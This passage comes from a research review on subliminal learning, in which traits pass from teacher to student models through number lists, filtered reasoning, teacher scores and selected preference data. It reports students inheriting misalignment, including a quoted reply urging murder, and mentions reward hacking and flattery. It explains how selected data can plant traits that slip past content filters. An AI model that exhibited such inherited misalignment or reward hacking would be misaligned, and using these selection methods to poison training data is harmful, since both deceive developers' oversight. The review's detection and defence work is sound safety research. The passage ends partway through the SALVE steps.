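Counting a student's answers can also miss a trait. In one run that trained all the weights on 500,000 lists, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student hardly ever output the word in the first thousand steps. Common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, so a growing preference doesn't appear in the answers until the word's probability passes the cutoff. Some reports of no transfer may therefore have missed a preference that was growing but still too weak for the student to output the word.

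Feng's results show that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but not how often it would arise in ordinary training. He chose the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, and Feng and colleagues did the same in their later paper. A developer would choose one that makes the model good at its task. The eagle result also fits poorly with a simple rule that higher ranks need more data, because the preference transferred most strongly at rank 128 with only 10,000 lists. The post covers cats, owls and dogs, so it doesn't settle this case.

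The rule also fails in another experiment from the same post. Feng took a large set of ordinary prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and kept the 5% for which an owl prompt most strengthened that preference. He then trained OLMo-2-1B to favour the preferred replies, using direct preference optimization. This time transfer grew with rank when the student told stories or answered everyday questions, but not when it named a favourite animal in one word.

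The training method alone does not seem to cause the reversal. When Feng applied it to number lists, with the teacher's continuation as the preferred reply, training on about 26,000 pairs had almost no effect at any rank, while training on 250,000 passed on the trait at every rank. The kind of data or the smaller model may matter more, but he offers no explanation.

### Does the optimizer have to be adaptive?

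With plain gradient descent, a weight whose gradient is a thousand times larger than another's moves a thousand times as far. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. With a learning rate of η, it changes the weight by roughly

−η m / √v

Dividing by √v cancels the typical size of each weight's gradient, so all the weights move by broadly similar amounts. Optimizers that rescale each weight's step this way are called adaptive.

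Blank and colleagues concluded that language models need an adaptive optimizer for subliminal learning, because plain gradient descent did not pass on the cat preference in their experiments. To check whether gradient descent had just learned less, they adjusted the learning rate until both methods fitted the training data about equally well, and gradient descent still did not pass on the preference.

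They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients dominate each step and obscure the weak signal along the teacher's steering vector. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size, the student acquired the preference. This suggests that Adam helps mainly by limiting the updates to a few outlier weights, and that a fixed step size can work if those weights are frozen.

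Others got plain gradient descent to work without that intervention. Nief and colleagues report similar transfer with Adam, gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales the update to a whole matrix. Morgulis and Hewitt found transfer with gradient descent in four models after searching for suitable settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used a learning rate of 0.3, 1,500 times the rate they used with Adam. Tang and colleagues also needed a much higher learning rate for gradient descent than for Adam when they trained Pythia-160M.

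Adaptive optimizers are therefore unnecessary, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the gradient-descent result using the settings of Nief and colleagues. Both groups used prompted teachers and 10,000 lists, so neither the kind of teacher nor the amount of data explains their different results.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main tests. In the last column, every group except Tang and colleagues relied on LoRA.

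| Study | Student | Source of the teacher's trait | Number lists | Training all weights | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 10,000 | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights | Prompt | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer |
| Feng | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | Up to 1 million | Transfer with enough data | Not reported |
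| Morgulis and Hewitt | Four models with 3 to 7 billion weights | Steering vector | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer |

The teacher probably accounts for part of the difference. Morgulis and Hewitt got a stronger signal from their trained steering vectors than from prompts. With prompted teachers, only Qwen of their four models showed a clear effect, even with LoRA and Adam. Blank and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained all the student's weights. The trait did not transfer from prompted teachers, but students of teachers steered toward styles such as pirate speech picked up some of the style. The steered teachers each wrote 100,000 lists, so the extra data may have contributed.

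Tang and colleagues trained every weight of Pythia-160M by plain gradient descent, without LoRA or Adam, and the preference still transferred. This model has less than a fortieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B, so 10,000 lists may affect it more. They also measured the exact probability of the animal's name instead of counting sampled answers. In this model, longer training can strengthen transfer but also makes the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

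No experiment changes all these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. Feng's comparison is the clearest because he kept the model and the kind of teacher the same and varied the data. It suggests that LoRA greatly reduces the number of lists needed to pass on a prompted preference in Qwen. Using 10,000 lists and a low rank makes the effect look more general than it is, though "artifact" is too strong a word for it.

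### The same prompt in training and testing

Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the usual experiments, this prompt precedes both the number lists in training and the questions about animals afterwards. Nief and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt used in training differs from the one used with the questions, replacing the default with either an empty prompt or one that introduces the model as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. These are the results for the wolf preference at rank 32. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

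| Prompt in training | Tested with default Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained under the default prompt named the wolf in half of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. Even the 12.9% probably doesn't come from transfer. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf at almost the same rate with an empty prompt, so the untrained model may well do so too. If it does, the 8.9% baseline applies only to the default prompt.

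Training under one prompt can also make an answer less likely under another. The student that named the wolf 95.7% of the time with the ChatGPT prompt did so only 0.7% of the time with the Qwen prompt, well below the baseline. Researchers who test a model under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a strong preference.

Matching prompts do not always make the trait appear. With the ChatGPT prompt at both stages, students named the cat in at most 1.3% of their answers and the owl in at most 1.5%, whatever the rank. The preference for wolves transfers unusually well with that prompt.

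### The model's name as a switch

A LoRA correction is separate from the original weights, so researchers can apply it at some tokens in a conversation and not others. Nief and colleagues used this to find where the trait enters the computation. Applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference, while applying it everywhere except at that word recovered little.

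They narrowed the location further to the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network, which process each token separately. Applying the correction only in these layers and only at the name was enough to bring back the trait. They propose that the name acts as a gate, meaning that these layers add the signal for the preference when the student processes "Qwen", and attention carries it to later tokens.

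A further test supports this. The researchers copied the output of those layers from a student with the Qwen prompt into the untrained model with the ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared even when they inserted this output at many tokens other than the name. Inserting it at the last token before the answer had no effect, which suggests that attention has to carry it forward from an earlier position.

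In a language model, each token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it, which helps explain why the opening prompt can play this role. The state at the word "Qwen" is the same whether the user then asks for numbers or for a favourite animal. Any change the student makes to that state while learning numbers will therefore be fully present when the user asks about animals. If the prompt is different, the state at that position is also different, and the same change may have another effect.

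The effect of the name itself is less predictable. Nief and colleagues replaced the default prompt with other texts, using the same text in training and testing. The table gives the highest rate across the ten ranks they tried, which makes chance successes somewhat more likely to appear.

| Text used in training and testing | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt | 39.0% | 71.9% | 21.4% | 50.4% |
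| "Claude", made by Anthropic | 2.6% | 14.9% | 41.9% | 75.8% |
| "You are helpful." | 1.8% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Nonsense sentences | 3.7% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |

Calling the model Claude strengthened the preferences for owls and wolves but nearly eliminated those for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts without a name usually have weak effects. This holds for "You are helpful." but less well for the nonsense text, which includes a line about a ceiling fan that turns counterclockwise on Tuesdays. With the nonsense text, the owl preference transferred about as well as with the default prompt and the eagle preference was still strong, so distinctive text can evidently work the way a name does.

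The text does not have to be in the system prompt either. When the researchers trained under the default system prompt but moved that prompt's text to the start of the user's message for testing, the owl rate reached 57.9%, more than double its previous peak.

Schrodi and colleagues found that some transfer can occur with an empty system prompt, and Nief and colleagues later confirmed this for owls and wolves. In this case, the number task and the animal question share only the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Switching the correction on only at these markers restored the effect, while switching it off there or training without the markers removed it. The effect with an empty prompt is small. The wolf rate peaked at 19.9%, compared with about 13% for students from the other training prompts, and the owl rate never exceeded 1.9%.

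Transfer does not always require shared opening text. Tang and colleagues found it in models that had never learned a chat format. Their students trained on raw text such as "Here is a number sequence:" followed by numbers, and were tested on completing phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". The two kinds of text share no system prompt, turn markers or fixed opening. The name "Qwen" is one place where a student can store the trait, but other models can evidently store it in a way that does not depend on any particular word.

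## Whether teacher and student must share starting weights

Cloud and colleagues concluded in 2025 that transfer through number lists requires a teacher and student made from the same base model. Their comparison of GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5 could not show which shared property mattered, but later experiments changed the properties separately. Transfer still occurred when the models did not share any given one of them, though transfer through numbers was usually much weaker.

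### Steering vectors from another model

If a trait reaches the student as a steering vector, the teacher's numbers should mostly reflect the vector's side effects in that particular model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They computed a vector in each model for each of ten traits (four animals and six emotions). They then took text that one model had written under a trait prompt and measured whether adding a vector for that trait made the text easier for a model to predict.

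A model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own numbers, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The vectors helped in every combination of two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on parts of the vector specific to a model or its close relatives.

However, OLMo's vectors did not help predict Qwen's unfiltered replies either, which could mention the trait openly. A vector that means "cat" should make text about cats easier to predict, whichever model wrote it. The test may therefore miss effects that the two models share. It also measures how well a model with fixed weights predicts text, which may differ from what a student would learn by training on that text.

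Some training experiments have found transfer between models with different starting weights. Schrodi and colleagues reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. After training, the Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before. The Qwen student named it in 57 to 80%, depending on the LoRA settings. Each setting had only one run, but further runs on 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap.

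### Changing one shared property at a time

Tang and colleagues carried out the most systematic test in October 2026. They worked mainly with 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, comparing pairs of models that share only their random initialization, only the order of their pretraining text, or neither. In OLMo models with about a billion weights, they varied the initialization and the pretraining text, using models trained on three different public collections.

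They also paired Pythia-160M with the larger Pythia-410M and with OLMo-1B. These networks have different shapes, so the teacher and student cannot share starting weights.

Each student trained on 10,000 of its teacher's number lists, and the researchers compared it with a control student trained with the same settings. For each student, they averaged the probability it gave to the animal's name over 50 unfinished sentences such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the".

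Most pairs of models had ten teachers, each trained with different settings, and each teacher taught students using 30 to 56 further combinations of settings. The comparisons cover about 72,000 students in total.

### Counting students that beat every control

Many of these settings work badly for a given pair of models, so an average could hide transfer that appears under only a few of them. Tang and colleagues therefore counted "exceedances", which are students that give the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal, whatever settings those controls used. This standard is demanding because a student has to beat the highest-scoring control as well as its own control.

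Some students would pass by chance, since they outnumber the controls by about ten to one. To estimate how many, the researchers took each group of runs with identical settings, picked one run at random to treat as the control, and counted again. They repeated this 20,000 times. In all ten conditions in the table, the real count was higher than every recount.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance level | Median gain | Largest gain |
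|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different text order | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same text order | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different text | 37% | 4.8% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
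| Different initialization, same text | 48% | 5.8% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Different sizes or architectures** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The chance level is the share that only 5% of the recounts exceeded. Gains are measured in percentage points over the student's matched control, and only for students that beat every control. In the fourth row, for example, 19% of students beat every control, and half of those gained less than one point.

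The medians also combine results that vary by animal. When Pythia models shared neither initialization nor text order, the median gain among successful students was 5.6 points for dogs but 0.4 for pigs. When the models had different initializations but the same text order, transfer was not significant for lions: 98 of 1,800 students of lion-preferring teachers beat every control, which is within the range expected by chance.

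Averaged over all students, Pythia students made from the teacher's own base model gained about 45 points more in dog preference than students that shared neither its initialization nor its text order. Students that shared only the initialization gained about 7 points more, so the initialization accounts for only a small part of the advantage. Sharing only the text order gave no advantage. In OLMo, students made from the teacher's own base model also had a large advantage, but sharing the initialization made no detectable difference.

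These teachers also tended to write much shorter lists than the base model, so list length rather than the trait could explain a difference between a student and its control. But if short lists had a general effect, the probabilities of other animals should change too. In two cases where dog transfer between different models was large enough to examine, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, and no other tested animal gained more than 0.1 points.

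### Mislabelled models and imperfect copies

The public Pythia collection includes three models that were supposedly trained on text in the same order as the original model but from different random starting weights. Tang and colleagues examined the saved weights and found that the three models did start out different, but after one training step their weights were identical to the original's. The models therefore could not be used to test the effect of different starting weights. The researchers instead pretrained two new models, each with its own random starting weights, along with a fresh copy of the original for comparison.

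The mislabelled models share both their initial values and their text order with the original Pythia-160M, yet transfer between them and the original was much weaker than transfer within the original. Tang and colleagues traced the difference to the optimizer, Adam, which had kept its running averages from the first gradient. That gradient had been computed with the discarded weights, so the cosine between the models' next update and the original's was only 0.67, although the researchers had expected a value close to 1. By the end of pretraining, the models were about as far from the original as models trained on the text in another order.

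The fresh copy used the same random initialization, text order and training software version as the original, but was trained on 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changes how the computer rounds and adds up numbers. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that share an initialization but not a text order. Two models made by the same recipe can thus end up with different weights and lose most of the transfer. This means a student pretrained separately from its teacher is not equivalent to one made from the teacher's base model, even if every planned setting matches.

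### Longer training and damaged students

Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training, up to 20 passes through the lists, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so the damage does not explain the transfer. But a developer would probably stop training earlier or reject such a student, so the gain of 61 points is a poor guide to what would happen in practice. Transfer was still statistically detectable after much shorter training, however, and OLMo students acquired preferences with almost no loss in language ability.

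The length of training also affects the comparison between pairs. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, average transfer of the dog preference peaked after 3 to 10 passes and then declined. Between different Pythia models, it was still rising after 20 passes. The researchers then kept each teacher's lists fixed and changed only the student. The student from the teacher's own base model had the stronger preference at every point in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and in all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the other two Pythia comparisons, a student from a different model overtook it late in training.

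### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared in Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Among Pythia-160M models, every student acquired some of the preference, whether or not it had the same initialization as its teacher or saw its training text in the same order, and students made from the teacher's base did not consistently acquire more.

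The researchers then tried 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of several sizes, an OLMo model from the chip company AMD, and two small Qwen models. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of them. In the other four, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion weights. In 13 pairs, the student's preference rose more with a teacher made from the other model than with one made from the student's own base model. When the AMD model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B, the difference was about 30 percentage points. The strength of the teachers' own preferences explains only part of this, because in 5 of the 13 pairs the more effective teacher had the weaker preference.

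These results provide less evidence about hidden signals than the number experiments do, because much of the transfer between different models seems to depend on the probability of the animal's name. The method also requires models that split text into tokens in compatible ways.

### Some models teach better than they learn

Swapping the teacher and student can greatly change how much of a trait transfers. Among OLMo models, the one pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages, passed on its preference for elephants comparatively well to the other two. The one pretrained on Dolma, a broader collection, was better at acquiring the preference from the other two.

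A second reproduction of Pythia-160M was made with newer software that lowered the learning rate more slowly during pretraining. Its number lists strongly affected the original model and the other reproduction, but their lists had little effect on it. It was also the teacher's base model in the two cases where a student with a different base model overtook the student that shared the teacher's.

These roles vary with the animal and the distillation method. The differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs. When students were trained on probabilities, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to larger Pythia models about as well as to a copy of itself, but learned little from them. When students were trained on number lists, the dog preference passed somewhat more strongly from Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M than in the other direction, relative to how likely the student was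 to name dogs before training.

### Teaching and learning develop at different stages of pretraining

Tang and colleagues studied the two roles separately by making teachers and students from different stages of the same pretraining run. When teacher and student came from the same stage, transfer through numbers was weak for much of Pythia's 143,000-step pretraining and then rose sharply, at a point that differed between models. Weak preferences in the teachers do not readily explain the delay, because fine-tuning could already give teachers from early stages an almost perfect preference.

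The researchers then paired 13 stages between steps 75,000 and 143,000 in every combination. Transfer was weak if both models came from before the rise. It generally grew if the teacher came from a later stage, and also if the student did. A simple formula describes most of the pattern:

transfer from teacher stage t to student stage s ≈ aₜ bₛ

Here aₜ measures how well a teacher from stage t passes on a preference, and bₛ how readily a student from stage s acquires one. To see how this produces asymmetry, suppose that an early stage has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and a late one has a = 0.9 and b = 0.7. In this invented example, transfer is 0.56 from early to late, but only 0.18 from late to early. Between two early models it is 0.16, even though a late student would learn a lot from the same teacher's numbers, so weak transfer doesn't show that those numbers carry little of the preference. Tang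 and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-160M, which was a better teacher than student at step 85,000.

The formula accounted for 85 to 97% of the variation across 13 such grids. Adding a term that grows when the two stages are close together raised this to 95 to 98%, and the fuller formula also predicted combinations left out of the fitting. So similar starting weights seem to have some effect, but most of the variation depends on how well each model performs its role as teacher or student. The same description fit three of four OLMo models well and the fourth less well.

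With probabilities instead of numbers, both abilities appeared much earlier. Teachers could pass on a preference from about step 2,000, while students could acquire one only from about step 4,000. In all 33 grids that tested this, teachers from step 2,000 influenced students from later stages, but later teachers, despite having stronger preferences, had almost no effect on students from step 2,000. A student therefore has to develop some structure during pretraining, which randomly initialized weights lack, before it can respond to the signal.

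### Selecting ordinary data to suit a trait

A trait can also transfer through data that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt p has a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. Developers use such data to train models to favour the better reply. The researchers choose a system prompt s that describes a trait and score each pair of replies by

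w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

where P is the probability under a teacher model, with or without the system prompt. Suppose the preferred reply is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, and becomes three times as likely when the prompt tells the model to love owls. Then w = log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them without the system prompt. They call the method logit-linear selection.

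The method rests on an approximate regularity in language models. The log-probability of a reply behaves roughly like the inner product of two long lists of numbers:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

The list ψ depends only on the prompt and reply, and φ only on the system prompt. The trait corresponds to a direction v, the difference between φ with the trait prompt and φ without it. A pair's score is approximately the inner product of v with the difference between its two replies' ψ lists. Most pairs are unrelated to the trait, but in nearly all of them this difference points very slightly toward or away from v.

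Many slight tendencies can add up to a strong one. Suppose each selected pair contributes an arrow of about length 1, with a component of only 0.02 along v and the rest in a random direction. For 10,000 pairs, the components along v add up to 200. The random parts mostly cancel and add up to only about 100, the square root of 10,000. The total points mainly along v, although no single pair reveals the trait. Real training is more complicated than adding arrows, but the example shows why inspecting pairs one at a time can miss the effect of the whole dataset.

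Aden-Ali and colleagues used the method to give models animal preferences and the persona of an evil ruler, and to make them reply in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* also reports that a selected subset keeps its effect when the student and teacher have different architectures. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with another preference dataset. They selected pairs that encouraged flattery of the user or misalignment, and these effects also carried over to different student models.

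Shetty's lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026) describes earlier measurements that may explain why traits can transfer between different models. In a wide range of language models, about 10,000 dimensions capture most of the table of log-probabilities that a model gives to many continuations in many contexts. The table's rows are also related in similar ways across models. For instance, if the effect of an owl prompt in one model roughly equals a certain mixture of the effects of other prompts, much the same mixture should match its effect in another. If the two models also respond similarly to those other prompts, replies that fit the owl prompt in one will tend to fit it in the other.

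Shetty adds that the structure is absent at initialization and develops during pretraining, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models can learn a preference only after some pretraining. The relations also persist when the continuations are random nonsense, so unrelated models may agree slightly even about text with no evident meaning. This could help explain weak transfer through numbers, but the link is speculative because the measurements are of fixed models' probabilities, not of what students learn.

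### Why natural text differs from numbers

Transfer between models through natural text is less surprising than transfer through numbers. Ordinary replies differ in subject, tone and wording, and models trained on similar text learn similar associations between these features. In almost any model, a reply about a forest at night might fit an owl prompt slightly better than one about a car park. A dataset selected for such replies can contain thousands of these faint associations without including the word "owl". *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 study that Feng and colleagues discuss, likewise found that preferences can pass between model families through filtered natural text, and follow-up work attributed this to subtle traces of meaning left in the text.

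Number lists offer far fewer associations of this kind, so most of a trait's effect on them is probably specific to the model that wrote them. Feng and colleagues cite a supporting comparison by Shah and colleagues, in which influence carried over to a different model less readily through numbers than through natural language.

Some numbers do have shared meanings, though. Many models could associate 101 with dalmatians, for example, and Tang and colleagues filtered their lists only for format. Ordinary associations like this one could explain some of the weak transfer between their models. That would still be transfer without a common base, but it wouldn't require the models to share any arbitrary links between numbers and traits.

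### The theorem and the word "only"

Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers only students that begin with their teacher's starting weights, so it does not rule out transfer between different models. The conclusion that such transfer does not occur came from experiments that found none, but they tested few pairs of models and could have missed weak effects.

The explanation from the digit classifiers also does not settle how transfer between Pythia and OLMo works. The digit students that succeeded with new internal layers still had their teacher's output heads, but Pythia and OLMo share no such part. Their shared associations, or the similar structure of their probabilities, are more plausible explanations, but Tang and colleagues consider the mechanism an open question.

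Shared starting weights are sufficient for the theorem's limited guarantee, and in the number experiments they favoured transfer far more than any other condition. Tang and colleagues' results show that subliminal learning can also happen between models without a common base, which does not contradict the theorem.

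## Misalignment in filtered data, and attempts to detect and stop its transfer

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. This side effect is called emergent misalignment, and Cloud and colleagues used it to make the misaligned teacher models for their 2025 experiments.

### Harmful answers learned from numbers and reasoning

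In the number experiment, the filter deleted 34 numbers with bad associations. According to the news site ECOticias, the student still gave misaligned answers to eight neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The base model, GPT-4.1, gave none, and control students stayed below 1%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the student's false answers rose by a small but statistically significant 2%.

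IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes misalignment that also passed through reasoning. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered chains of thought gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control students trained on similar reasoning from aligned teachers did not. The title of a Live Science article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), quotes one of the harmful replies from these experiments. The controls show that the training procedure did not cause the misalignment, but chains of thought contain ordinary language, so a filter could have missed faint signs of the teacher's attitude.

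Open-weight models differ widely in how readily they pick up misalignment from numbers. Liu and colleagues used a system prompt to make teacher models malicious, then trained students of the same base model on the teachers' number lists. Qwen2.5-7B students gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Llama-3.1-8B students.

They also tested transfer between models. Each of three teachers wrote 40,000 lists. For each student, they ranked the lists by how much the malicious prompt raised each list's probability under the student's base model, then trained the student on the top 10,000. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers.

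| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Gemma-3-12B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

The rate stayed below 1% whenever the teacher and student came from different models, even though each student had trained on the lists that seemed most likely to affect it. This result is somewhat reassuring about number lists from an unrelated model, but few developers train models on such lists.

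### When the teacher only scores the student's text

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used data closer to what developers train on. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to get 12 kinds of request. For each kind, they generated 4,100 training prompts, each with a good reply and a harmful one. They made a teacher by fine-tuning a model on the harmful replies to one kind of request. The student started from the same model without that fine-tuning and trained on harmless requests covering 29 subjects.

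Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash removed misaligned replies from the teacher's output. It also graded the students' answers for alignment and coherence on a 0–100 scale. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsensical answers.

The students learned in three ways. Some trained on the teacher's text, and others on its full probabilities for that text. The rest used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the replies and the teacher reports only how probable it finds each token the student wrote. Training makes a token more or less likely according to

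log P(token, teacher) − log P(token, student)

Suppose a student would continue a sentence with "carefully" 80% of the time and "quickly" 20% of the time, while the teacher gives each word a 50% chance. Then "carefully" scores log(0.5/0.8), or about −0.47, and "quickly" scores log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Training moves the student toward "quickly", even though neither word contains anything for a filter to catch.

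The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers, averaged over several teachers. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time and the base model 6.7%.

| What the student learned from | Trained on general requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities for its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

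On general requests, a teacher that only scored the student's text passed on more misalignment than one that wrote the text. Askin and colleagues believe they are the first to show transfer through scoring alone. They checked whether training had merely reinforced harmful replies that the student occasionally wrote by chance. They deleted those replies before each update, which removed 15 to 20% of the student's text, but after three passes the student was as misaligned as without the filter.

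These rates are not comparable with the 10% from 2025, because the questions and the grading differ. The general requests are also closer to the trait than number lists are, since they include advice and tutoring, where a slightly careless reply can pass a filter. Mathematics, a stricter test, transferred much less misalignment despite supplying about six times as many examples per pass, but the students still ended up well more misaligned than the base model.

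In another comparison, the students learned the teacher's probabilities for the mathematics problems' reference solutions, which the teacher had not written. These students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. Filtering the text could not have helped, because the misalignment came entirely from the probabilities.

### The teacher's task and its subject

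Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. A student whose teacher had learned to give harmful medical advice was more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write harmful medical summaries. Askin and colleagues found this pattern with all three training methods and in models they fine-tuned directly on harmful replies. Safety tests that vary only the subject of the questions could therefore miss much of the variation in a model's behaviour.

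The rule has exceptions. Misalignment spreads strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. When the teacher was misaligned in medical tutoring, one Qwen3-14B student gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice, 65.2% of those for medical tutoring and 45.2% of those for financial tutoring. This student was therefore misaligned more often on a similar task in the same subject than on the same task in a different subject. Requests also differ in how much room they leave for a coherent but harmful answer. A question about a risky investment, for example, leaves much more room than a request to summarise a mathematical passage.

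An experiment with the same model shows that the pattern comes from the teacher rather than the text. Askin and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and had one misaligned model write the replies while another supplied the probabilities. The table gives the student's average rate across four kinds of request.

| Model that supplied the probabilities | Replies by the medical tutoring model | Replies by the sports summary model |
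|---|---|---|
| Misaligned in medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Misaligned in sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the model that supplied the probabilities had a large effect, while changing the model that wrote the text had little. The choice of prompts still affects the strength of the transfer, as the mathematics results show.

### Relevance to ordinary development

Askin and colleagues note that developers increasingly combine on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who uses one version of a model to help train another from the same base also meets the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest. IBM notes in particular that if a misaligned model writes the reasoning used to train the next generation, the new model could inherit the misalignment even when the data look safe.

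Evidence from real pipelines is more limited than evidence from teachers that researchers deliberately made misaligned. Askin and colleagues cite one study of a production pipeline in which a model had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Filtering out the episodes that contained the hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. This resembles the 2025 result, though reward hacking is a more visible source of misalignment than a list of numbers. Hu and colleagues mention two other 2026 studies as early evidence of similar effects outside purpose-built datasets, including one on models that learn from neutral data to agree with users.

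Madl found a mild case of this transfer in OLMo-2-1B, a small public model. Its chat version uses cautious words such as "usually" and "avoid" more often than its base model does. Madl distilled a fresh student from the chat version, leaving the tested word out of both the text and the loss. The student's use of that word still rose by 6 to 28% of the chat version's increase. The trait is harmless and the model's developers did not try to hide it, but they did not create it for an experiment on subliminal learning.

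### Filtering and paraphrasing

Content filters, which examine only the text, failed to stop the transfer in the 2025 experiments and again in experiments by Askin and colleagues. Leaving the trait word out of the loss does not stop it either. When Madl tried this with brand names, the student's probability for the omitted name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level.

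He also tried a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms, 55 of which were single tokens. Five of the blocked words he tested still became between 1,000 and 100,000 times more likely. The list contained only a few of the words with similar output vectors, so the rest could still carry the preference. In one run with another trait, leaving out the 100 most similar tokens as well cut the trait word's probability from 0.49 to 0.03, but this works only for someone who already knows which word to protect.

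Filtering by divergence tokens works better than filtering by meaning, but it requires teachers with other traits for comparison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also show in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that a dataset that is harmless when tested alone may be harmful in a mixture.

Paraphrasing is meant to destroy the signal without finding it. Schrodi and colleagues reported that it worked, which fits the comparison of a teacher to a random network in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. However, Askin and colleagues cite two studies in which subliminal learning occurred through paraphrased data, and one of these involved misalignment. A model that paraphrases text also chooses words, so it can act as a teacher itself, as it did in one of Blank and colleagues' experiments. Paraphrasing therefore seems a poor safeguard unless the model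 doing it is free of the trait.

### Recovering the trait as a readable prompt

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. If a teacher with prompt s* wrote the training data, the model's average loss on them under another prompt s is

loss(s) = H + D(s*, s)

Here H is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's replies and D measures how differently the model writes under the two prompts. D is never negative and is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can predict the data better. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and no one can test every possible prompt, so SALVE looks for a good approximation in three steps.

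1. Put 128 trainable lists of numbers, called a soft prompt, where the system prompt's tokens would go. Adjust them until the model predicts the data well, without changing its weights.
2. Ask the model to state its system prompt in words.
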